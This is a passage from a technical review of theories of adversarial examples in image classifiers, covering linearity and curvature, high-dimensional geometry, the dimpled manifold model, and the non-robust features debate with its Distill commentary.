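They take this as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is mostly a first-order effect. It is good evidence for the perturbations they used, which changed pixels by at most 0.5% of their range, or 1.3 brightness steps. A smooth loss curves little over such a short distance. FGSM training collapses at perturbations several times as large, where the second term of the bound can dominate.

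For each training image, Qin and colleagues searched for the perturbation at which the linear prediction of the loss was most wrong, then trained the network to reduce both that error and the predicted rise in loss. Training was much faster than with PGD because gradient attacks need fewer steps when the loss is nearly linear. On ImageNet, they reported 47% accuracy under a strong attack with ε = 4/255, the best result at the time. On CIFAR-10, they matched the best published result at ε = 8/255.

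Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues had reached a similar method from the opposite direction in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018). They noticed that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved around images. To find out whether low curvature could produce robustness by itself, they trained networks on clean images with a penalty on

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

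where z is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient and h is a small distance. The penalty is large if the gradient changes quickly along the direction that an attacker would take. The resulting networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones.

Both methods reduce risk by making networks more linear near their images. A simple model shows why this is compatible with what the 2014 paper recommended, even though it seems to be the opposite. Suppose that the loss rises by gr + ½κr² at distance r along the attack direction, where g is the slope at the image and κ is the curvature, and that a rise of 1 changes the label.

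| Slope g | Curvature κ | Distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 1 | −1 | never reached |

If the loss rises in a straight line, making it ten times less steep puts the nearest error ten times further away. If it curves upwards, the same reduction in slope puts the nearest error only about a fifth further away, because the curvature causes most of the rise in loss. This is what happens in a network after FGSM training has collapsed. The gradient at the image is a poor guide to the loss nearby, and errors are still close. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted the curvature in the last row, where the loss levels off before it reaches the threshold, as it does for a unit that truly saturates, but the nonlinearity that networks acquired in practice mostly curved the loss upwards.

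The same distinction matters for a claim from January 2026. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) study "unlearnable" images, which carry faint perturbations so that a network trained on them learns nothing useful about clean images. They use a linear classifier to compute the perturbations, which takes less than a minute. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images perturbed this way labelled only 12.8% of clean test images correctly, against 92.1% after normal training. It had learned to classify images by their perturbations instead. When the researchers added randomly chosen training perturbations to clean test images, the network gave the label belonging to the perturbation 96.4% of the time. A deep network will evidently learn an almost linear rule if one fits the training data.

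They also argue that unlearnable images work by making networks more linear, and they measure linearity by the loss of accuracy under FGSM. When 90% of the training images were perturbed, FGSM at ε = 1/255 reduced the network's accuracy by 55 points, compared with 20 points for a network trained on only the clean 10%. Seven other ways of making unlearnable images also increased the damage. But FGSM can do more damage because a network is steeper, not only because it is straighter. They also report that their perturbations generally increase the singular values of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of all the scores' input gradients, so the networks had become steeper. Either γ or the cosine in GradAlign could test whether the networks had also become straighter, since neither depends on accuracy under attack.

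## Explanations from high-dimensional geometry, from 2018

In 2018, several groups began to argue that adversarial examples come from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, regardless of the kind of function a network computes. They relied on a mathematical effect called concentration of measure, by which most points of a high-dimensional sphere lie close to any region that covers a non-negligible share of it. So if a classifier errs on a small share of the sphere, almost every point is close to an error.

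### Why most of a sphere is near its equator

On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. For n = 500, that is 0.045. A random point's height above or below the equator is one such coordinate, so nearly all of the surface lies within a few multiples of 0.045 of the equator, whichever point is the north pole.

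Suppose a classifier errs only on a round cap at the pole that covers 1% of the surface. In three dimensions, the cap is far from the equator. In 500 dimensions, so little of the surface lies high up that the cap must extend down to a height of 0.10 to cover 1%.

| Dimensions | Share of the sphere within 0.1 of a given half | Distance from the equator to a cap covering 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.27 |
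| 50 | 76% | 0.33 |
| 500 | 98.7% | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | over 99.999% | 0.03 |

An isoperimetric inequality shows that, of all regions of a given area on a sphere, a cap lies furthest on average from the rest of the sphere. Arranging the errors in any other shape would therefore not increase their average distance from other points.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this idea on a dataset simple enough to analyse exactly. Goodfellow was a co-author of the Google Brain paper, which was first posted as "Adversarial Spheres". Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier predicts which sphere the point is on. Checking whether the point's distance from the centre is more than 1.15 solves the task perfectly.

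The researchers trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so the correct label never changes. On the inner sphere, the nearest errors were an average of 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, although some may have existed.

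They also trained a network whose units square their inputs. After a suitable rotation of the input, this network compares the sum α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² with 1, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. It classifies every point correctly only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. Every α was in this range after training on 50 million points. When the network was trained on only 1 million, most were outside it (the paper gives 325 wrong values in one place and 394 in another), yet the network still made no errors on 20 million test points.

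An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose half of the α values are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so that all 500 are wrong. At a typical point on the inner sphere, each half of the coordinates accounts for about half of the squared length, and the sum is about 0.8, which is below 1. For an error, the coordinates with α = 1.2 would have to account for three quarters of the squared length, which happens by chance at fewer than one point in a hundred trillion. But an attacker can shift enough of the squared length to those coordinates by moving the point only 0.26.

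Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any classifier on the inner sphere. If its error rate is μ, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is how many standard deviations above the mean one has to go to leave a share μ of a bell curve beyond. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million allows 0.21. Doubling the distance therefore takes a ten-thousandfold reduction in errors. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million weights, and the distances they measured were all close to this limit.

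The limit does not depend on linearity, and the squaring network shows that a curved function can be fragile too. A flat boundary is even the best case, because it cuts a cap from the sphere, and a cap keeps the errors as far away as possible for a given error rate. However, the theorem doesn't explain why a network makes errors in the first place, and a linear response could still be one reason.

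Adversarial examples on the spheres can be avoided. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the distances between points to construct a classifier that is robust on the spheres, although standard networks are very hard to make robust on this task.

On MNIST, the error rate explains much less. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical region of errors, bounded by a plane, that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. This is possible because MNIST digits vary mainly in about 100 directions, while the sphere extends equally in every direction. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average. Mądry's adversarially trained network made twice as many errors on clean digits (1.4%), but the nearest errors found were about 5 away. So most of the ordinary network's fragility on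 MNIST must come from something other than its error rate.

### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, looked for limits that apply even to a classifier with no errors. They count any nearby point with a different label as an adversarial example. Their theorem for images makes two assumptions about a class. The classifier assigns at most half of the space of possible images to it, and the class is spread out, so that its probability density never exceeds some number U. (A class that filled the whole space evenly would have U = 1.) Then the share of the class that the classifier either mislabels or can be made to mislabel by a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most ε is at least

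1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

If a class filled half of the space evenly, U would be 2, and ε = 1 would be enough for 99.9% of its images. Opposite corners of the CIFAR-10 space are 55 apart, so this perturbation is very small.

Natural images are far more concentrated. Even a class that evenly filled a box 0.9 wide in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would have a U of about 10¹⁴¹, and the formula would give no guarantee for ε below about 7. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel value limits the L2 norm of a perturbation to about 1.7. If the images lie exactly on a thin manifold, U is infinite and there is no guarantee at all. Shafahi and colleagues answer that adding a little random noise to the images before attacking thickens the manifold, but the guarantee then covers the noisy images instead of the originals.

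The definition of an adversarial example also includes nearby points even if their true class has changed. When classes are spread out enough for the theorem to be useful, images of different classes may be close together. The guarantee is even weaker for L∞ perturbations, which Goodfellow and colleagues preferred, and Shafahi's group found that it cannot be improved much.

They also returned to the dispute about image size. They proved that if each pixel of an MNIST digit is replaced with a b × b block of copies, the smallest L2 perturbation to which every classifier is vulnerable grows by a factor of b. Tanay and Griffin's SVM had roughly followed this rule. In experiments, adversarially trained networks followed it too, but ordinary networks did not, which agrees with the results of Simon-Gabriel's group.

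CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool than networks for 56 × 56 digits, although the two kinds of image have almost the same number of pixel values. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the norm. Their theorems hold for boundaries of any shape, so they do not show whether linearity matters. Other researchers have used isoperimetric inequalities to study networks with random weights, as in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025).

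### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Such theorems are hard to apply to natural images because nobody knows exactly how those images are distributed. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues avoided this problem by taking one image at a time and adding Gaussian noise, whose distribution is known exactly.

If the decision boundary is flat, the error rate μ under noise with standard deviation σ determines the distance to the nearest error:

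distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image when σ = 0.1. The boundary is then 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 from the image. A typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 from the image, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used PGD to search for the nearest error. The typical distances were mostly close to those predicted for a flat boundary. For example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" when σ was 0.08. The formula predicts an error 0.246 away, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. The agreement was worse for an attack that allowed any wrong class, which found an error only 0.024 from the same photograph.

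This account relies on linearity more than the other geometric accounts do, because it assumes that the boundary is flat near the image. The results are good evidence that ordinary networks have roughly flat boundaries at this scale. They don't show that the scores or the loss rise linearly on the way to the boundary, which is a separate part of the linear explanation. The formula also doesn't explain why the boundary is so close. Its closeness may cause both the errors on noisy images and the adversarial examples.

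If the decision boundary is curved, an image can be far from every misclassified point even though noise causes many errors. For example, a classifier that mislabelled everything more than 5 away from a CIFAR-10 image would mislabel almost every noisy copy with σ = 0.1, yet no perturbation shorter than 5 would fool it. Ford and colleagues found a real exception in Mądry's MNIST network, which adversarial training had made more robust to small perturbations but no better at classifying noisy digits.

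The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies, without any assumption about the boundary, that at least half of the noisy copies themselves lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary again keeps the errors furthest away, and the five networks that Ford's group measured were close to this limit.

### Natural images and human vision

The perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that natural images do not fill a sphere and that the usual norms do not match human perception. It concludes that concentration of measure is "likely not by itself" the explanation for adversarial examples in practice.

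Gilmer and colleagues thought a similar theorem might hold for Gaussian data that vary widely in enough directions, but their MNIST result suggests that natural images vary in too few directions for this. Ford and colleagues' approach is a better reply, because noisy copies of an image lie close to a sphere around it in all dimensions, even if natural images lie on a thin manifold. But without the assumption of a flat boundary, their approach applies only to noisy images.

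The point about people is harder to answer, because the bounds apply to any classifier, including human vision. But the nearest error can still be far away if errors are rare enough, and Ford and colleagues note that networks are much worse than people at classifying noisy images. If people needed ten times as much noise as networks to reach an error rate of 1%, a flat boundary would put their nearest errors ten times as far away. Researchers also compute perturbations from a network's gradient, which they cannot do for a person, so people might be vulnerable to small perturbations that nobody knows how to find. Even so, geometry doesn't explain why networks make more errors in noise than people do.

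### A boundary with dimples

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, start from the thinness of the data manifold, as the boundary tilting account does, but they describe a curved boundary. Natural images can be pictured as a flat sheet in the middle of a box, with pictures of cats and guacamole scattered across it. Shamir and colleagues argue that the boundary runs along the sheet, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole, rather than standing upright between the groups like a wall.

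In their model, training shapes the boundary in two phases. The boundary first moves close to the sheet in a clinging phase, which is usually fast. In the slower dimpling phase that follows, it forms shallow dents that put each training image on the correct side. The network can keep the dents shallow by making its score change steeply in directions perpendicular to the sheet.

For example, suppose that the score for "cat" is 10z + h, where z is the height above the sheet and h is 1 at every picture of a cat and −1 at every picture of guacamole. The boundary, where the score is 0, lies 0.1 below the cat pictures and 0.1 above the guacamole pictures. Lowering a cat picture by slightly more than 0.1 changes its label, no matter how far away the nearest guacamole picture is. If the slope were 1 instead of 10, the perturbation would have to be ten times as large, but the boundary would need dents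 ten times as deep.

The model explains why perturbations look like noise. A perturbation perpendicular to the sheet doesn't move the image towards other natural images, and when it is spread over thousands of pixels, each pixel changes only slightly. The model also suggests that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the boundaries of different networks all run close to the same sheet.

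Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial training deepens the dents, so the boundary has to bend more sharply between neighbouring images. This makes training harder and can reduce accuracy on clean images. Once the dents are deep enough, the shortest route to the boundary runs partly along the sheet, so the perturbation starts to resemble the other class. This fits the earlier finding by Kim's group that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to the manifold.

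The researchers observed both phases in a small network trained on points on a line in a plane, and again with points on a flat sheet in three dimensions. They also report supporting experiments on natural images, for which they had to approximate the manifold.

The model requires the score to keep changing steeply over the short distance to the boundary, which is close to the linear explanation. However, the network need not be linear over long distances, and the dents themselves require nonlinearity. Shamir and colleagues also describe a trade-off similar to the one in the 2014 paper, since the steep gradients that make training easier also bring adversarial examples closer.

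### Adversarial examples on the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether every adversarial example lies off the manifold, which would make a classifier safe on natural images. They used a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, made by randomly shifting, rotating, shearing and rescaling the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. For any altered image, they could then search for the nearest image that this process could produce.

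For ordinary adversarial examples, the nearest such image was almost always the original letter. The perturbation was therefore nearly perpendicular to the manifold, as the dimpled manifold model later predicted. Results were similar on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, although the researchers had to approximate its manifold using each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

The researchers then looked for adversarial examples on the manifold by changing the settings used to generate an image, rather than changing its pixels directly. For the letters, these settings included shift and rotation. For other datasets, they trained generative networks to supply the settings. They found adversarial examples this way too, but with considerably more difficulty. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, and were usually larger than ordinary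 perturbations when measured in pixels.

Stutz and colleagues argue that adversarial examples on the manifold are ordinary generalisation errors. More training data made networks more robust to them but had little effect on robustness to regular adversarial examples. The existence of on-manifold examples rules out the claim that all adversarial examples lie off the manifold, but not the dimpled manifold model, which concerns the nearest ones. The errors on Gilmer's spheres also lay on the manifold, so a theory that covers only perturbations leaving it is incomplete. The results of Stutz and colleagues neither depend on linearity nor rule it out.

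### How much of image space one class fills

Salvatore and colleagues ask which inputs a network confidently assigns to a class, including inputs that look like nothing to people. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class such as "cat" as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise, follow the gradient that raises the confidence in "cat", and stop once it passes 90%. They then calculate the samples' participation ratio:

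(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Here D is the number of pixel values, and each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal axes. The ratio is roughly the number of directions in which the samples vary. Variances of 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 3, variances of 1, 0 and 0 give 1, and variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 2.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for natural images of one class. Another estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. An ImageNet network's ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. CLIP's was similarly high, even for a caption of random letters.

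Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set extending in nearly every direction comes close to almost any image, which is why small perturbations can reach it. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid in a space of 3,072 dimensions. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to the maximum, its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, roughly four times the usual perturbation limit on CIFAR-10, so the example shows the trend but doesn't explain why real perturbations are so small.

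They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, none of them trained to have a low-dimensional perceptual manifold. More robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random images were further from those manifolds. The most robust networks still had ratios of around 250. In the network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, some samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" looked like those animals, and the ratios for these classes were between 80 and 140. But a network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000, so a network can become considerably more robust while its manifold still has a very high dimension.

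Some of this correlation between dimension and distance is built into the method, so it doesn't show that high dimension causes fragility. Strictly, a perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions in any of these networks, because a small enough change to any pixel leaves the confidence above 90%. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out. The samples start as noise spread evenly in every direction, so if a tiny change is enough to make the network classify noise as a cat, they remain almost as evenly spread and the ratio is close to 3,072.

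A linear classifier would also have a perceptual manifold of nearly full dimension because, with two classes, the inputs it confidently assigns to one fill one side of a hyperplane. So high dimension is compatible with linearity but doesn't require it. Salvatore and colleagues doubt the linear explanation for a different reason, which is that PGD works better than FGSM.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the decision boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, mostly over the first few directions, and the boundary was usually also close in the directions between these.

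A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine independent directions between classes, so the search should find about nine. Finding up to 50 is strong evidence that the boundaries are not flat in every direction, even if they look flat in the two-dimensional slices that Ford's group plotted. Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training moves the boundary further from the images and makes it flatter, so the networks with more nearly linear boundaries were harder to fool.

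## Explanations from what networks learn: non-robust features and superposition, from 2019

The dot-product argument explains how an attacker can exploit a classifier's weights, but not why training produces weights that respond so strongly to patterns too faint for people to notice. Tanay and Griffin attributed this sensitivity to overfitting. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas, Santurkar and four MIT colleagues, argued instead that many of these faint patterns predict the label on new images as well as on training images, so a network trained for accuracy will use them.

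### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, labeled y = +1 or y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

- A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to agree with the label.
- It is robustly useful if this average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted δ for every image, that is, if the average of min y·f(x + δ) is above zero.
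- It is a useful, non-robust feature if it is useful on unaltered images but the attacker can push the average below zero.

An invented example with two pixels shows why training would favour a non-robust feature. The first pixel equals y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the second equals 0.01y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. The attacker may change each pixel by up to ε = 0.1.

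| | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when used alone | 84% | 98% |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.64 | −8.05 |

The second pixel predicts the label better than the first, although its signal is a hundred times fainter. The most accurate linear classifier divides each pixel's signal by the variance of its noise, which gives weights of 1 and 400. Its score averages 5 for images of the positive class, and it classifies 98.7% of images correctly. The attack shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1 × 401 ≈ 40, far more than the average score of 5.

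In the boundary tilting account, the faint direction held only noise, and using it helped the classifier little or not at all. Here the classifier needs the faint pixel to be accurate, so robustness can reduce accuracy. A classifier trained to withstand the attack would have to ignore that pixel, and its accuracy on clean images would fall to 84%.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this problem, with two bell-shaped clusters of points in any number of dimensions. They proved that, for a given total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction. They also found that adversarial training has roughly the effect of adding equal variance in every direction. Adding 0.01 to both variances in the two-pixel example changes the weights from 1 and 400 to 0.99 and 1.00. The average score is then about 1.0, and the attack shifts it by only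 0.2.

### A training set without most non-robust features

Their first experiment asked whether ordinary training would produce a robust network if the images contained only robust features. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so they used an adversarially trained network to select them:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with PGD, using perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5 (about 2.3 brightness steps per pixel value).
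2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Change the pixels of the random image, over 1,000 gradient steps, until the robust network's last hidden layer responds to it almost as it responds to x.
4. Give the result the label of x.

Any feature that the robust network uses should now match the label. Other features come mostly from the random starting image, so they should carry no information about the label. The researchers then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1.

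| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, L2 norm 0.25 | L2 norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images made with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images made with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The researchers changed only the training images and kept the training method the same, so the evidence is causal. Accuracy under the weaker attack rose from 4.5% to 48.2%. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered this figure by at most two points, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also got the same results when the new network had a different design from the one used to alter the images.

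This counts against any theory in which ReLUs or ordinary training are enough to make a network fragile. It is less of a problem for the more careful version of the linear explanation, because the new network may respond just as linearly as an ordinary one, but less steeply. The robustness also came from the adversarial training that produced the network in step 1, and the new network has only part of that robustness.

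### Learning from wrong labels

The second experiment is better known. The researchers chose a wrong class as the target for each CIFAR-10 training image. They then used 100 steps of PGD to find a perturbation, again with an L2 norm of at most 0.5, that made an ordinary network classify the image as the target. They labelled each altered image with its target class. To a person, the resulting training set looks completely mislabelled. They trained a new network on it from scratch and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

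They chose the targets at random in one version and used the next class on the list in the other, so that all cats were labeled "deer" and all birds "cat". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet whose classes they had merged into nine broad ones.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
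| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result with shifted targets is more surprising, because a network that learned from the visible animals would label test cats as deer and get almost every image wrong. The new network gave the true label to 43.7% of test images and the shifted label to 16.2%. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network instead, these figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's prediction, so they added little for the new network to learn from, and it learned mostly from the visible animals.

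The experiment is strong evidence that PGD perturbations contain patterns that also occur in natural images and predict their classes. If the perturbations exploited only quirks of one network, a second network could not have learned from them how to classify unaltered photographs. The result also limits the overfitting explanation, because patterns that a network had fitted by chance would not help on test images.

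The first network had learned weights for these patterns because they help predict the correct label. The 2014 argument did not explain why a network would learn such weights, but it still describes how an attacker exploits them.

### Transfer through shared features

If a pattern predicts the label in the data, separately trained networks are likely to learn it, and a perturbation that reverses it will fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the images with shifted targets, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images. This is a correlation across five designs, and a general similarity to the ResNet-50 could produce both results.

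Goodfellow and colleagues had also attributed transfer to what different models learn from the same data, but they thought the models all resembled one linear classifier. The newer account fits Tramèr's quadratic model better, because shared features need not be linear in the pixels. That model relied on the product of two pixels and did not share its adversarial examples with a linear model. The newer account also offers a reason why the perturbations that fool different networks overlap, which Tramèr's group had measured but not explained.

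Ilyas and colleagues argue that local linearity is not a sufficient explanation for adversarial examples, because some of them violate it and less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. These are fair objections to the claim that linearity is the whole cause. But a feature that a small perturbation can reverse must change quickly over a short distance, and the simplest way to do that is to respond almost linearly.

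### The discussion in *Distill*

The paper drew so much attention that *Distill*, an online machine learning journal, invited other researchers to test and criticise it, and published six comments with replies in August 2019. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but each independently reproduced the wrong-label experiment. The participants disagreed about what the results mean, but none of them failed to reproduce a result.

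Goh asked whether the new network might be learning from robust features after all. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by only 0.1. The feature is robust because that is far too little to reverse its sign. With random targets, the feature starts out unrelated to the new labels, but the attack then moves it by 0.1 towards the label in every image. A network could learn from that small, consistent shift. With shifted targets, an image of a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of 0.9, so the feature still strongly indicates a cat.

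*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measures this leakage by training a linear classifier on only ten linear features, all provably robust. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so some of the 63.3% comes from robust features. Goh compares his figure with a total of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result. He calls 23.5% a weak lower bound because nonlinear robust features might leak more. With shifted targets, the classifier reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, so he found no leakage there. The experiment with shifted targets is therefore more reliable evidence, even though its accuracy is lower.

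In a second comment, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in linear models. For a linear feature with weights a, the usefulness under attack is

usefulness − ε‖a‖/s

where s is the standard deviation of a·x over the data, and ‖a‖ is the L1 norm for an L∞ attack or the L2 norm for an L2 attack. The subtracted term is the shift from the dot-product argument, measured against how much the score varies on real images. For the second pixel in the earlier example, it gives 0.89 − 0.1/0.0112 ≈ −8.

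Goh applied the formula to the main directions in which CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs vary. No single direction was both useful and fragile, because the fragile ones, made of fine detail, also predicted the class poorly. But he could construct a useful, non-robust feature by adding many of them together, because weak evidence adds up over many directions, just as the effect of an attack does. For instance, if 100 uncorrelated features each have a correlation of 0.05 with the label, their sum has a correlation of 0.5.

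He also found a flaw in the definition of useful, non-robust features. A robust, useful feature mixed with a fragile one counts as useful and non-robust, even though the fragile part predicts nothing. Such a mixture could not explain the experiment with shifted targets, because the attack would reverse only the fragile part, and the new network would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong class.

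Nakkiran's objection was that other adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) attacked one ResNet18 while requiring ten others to keep giving the correct label. His attack minimises

loss of the attacked network on the target class + average loss of the ten other networks on the true class

so it avoids any pattern that the eleven networks share. The table compares it with PGD on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the results of repeating the experiment with shifted targets.

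| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | New network trained on the examples: true labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Almost every image thus has adversarial examples of both kinds nearby. Nakkiran's do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learns only to give the wrong labels to what the pictures visibly show. The linear explanation fits them as well as it fits the other kind. If a network's input gradient is the sum of a part it shares with other networks and a part of its own, small changes add up along either part, but only the shared part needs a cause in the data. Liu's group had found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks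 are almost perpendicular to one another, which suggests that the networks' own parts are large.

Nakkiran also constructed a task without non-robust features, which he called adversarial squares. The images are all black or all white (−1 or +1 in every pixel), with noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can be robust here to any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.9. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images, and after one pass through them it was still robust. Once it fitted 99.9% of them, wrong labels included, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network became fragile by memorising wrong labels, much as in Tanay and Griffin's experiment with corrupted images. Its flexibility caused this, since the simplest linear rule is robust on this task.

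Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claimed only that some do, so removing the bugs from a network will not make it safe. They added that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the link between features and transfer, because the examples from which a network learns nothing useful are also the ones that do not transfer. This is a good reply, and it leaves a narrower thesis than the paper's title suggests.

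They also argued that networks rely more on the non-robust features than on the visible ones, citing the result of 43.7% against 16.2%. Nakkiran's replication suggests this is less general. With L∞ perturbations, his new network followed the visible animals more often (40.4%) than the perturbations (23.7%).

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) pointed out that networks can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% on the test set. In another experiment, he used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". A network trained only on the clothes then classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly.

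Wallace calls this a form of distillation, in which one network's labels pass on what it has learned to another. Engstrom and colleagues answered that features pass between the networks, as they had claimed. An early network may label a horse on grass "frog" because many frogs appear against green backgrounds, and green does predict frogs. Nakkiran's results help settle the matter, because his labels also came from a trained network's predictions, yet they taught a new network almost nothing about the true classes. Besides having consistent labels, the images must contain patterns that are useful on other images.

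Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer saw non-robust features as one case of a familiar problem, in which networks rely on superficial correlations and fail when these change. They cited networks that classified about half of ImageNet correctly from fine detail alone, in images that look plain grey to people. They also warned against treating resistance to small perturbations as robustness in general, because adversarial training had lowered one network's accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study a wider range of changes, but noted that most people had regarded sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would not have.

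*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses the partly philosophical question of whether patterns that people cannot see are real properties of the world or artefacts. It suggests that people may miss these patterns because their eyesight is not sharp enough or because they cannot grasp fine detail spread across a whole image.

### Small biases in human judgement

If the patterns predict real classes, people might respond to them a little too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, mostly at Google Brain and including Goodfellow, tested this in 2018 in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They gave each of ten ImageNet networks a first layer that blurs the image towards its edges, as the eye does. They then relied on transfer, making perturbations that fooled all ten networks at once.

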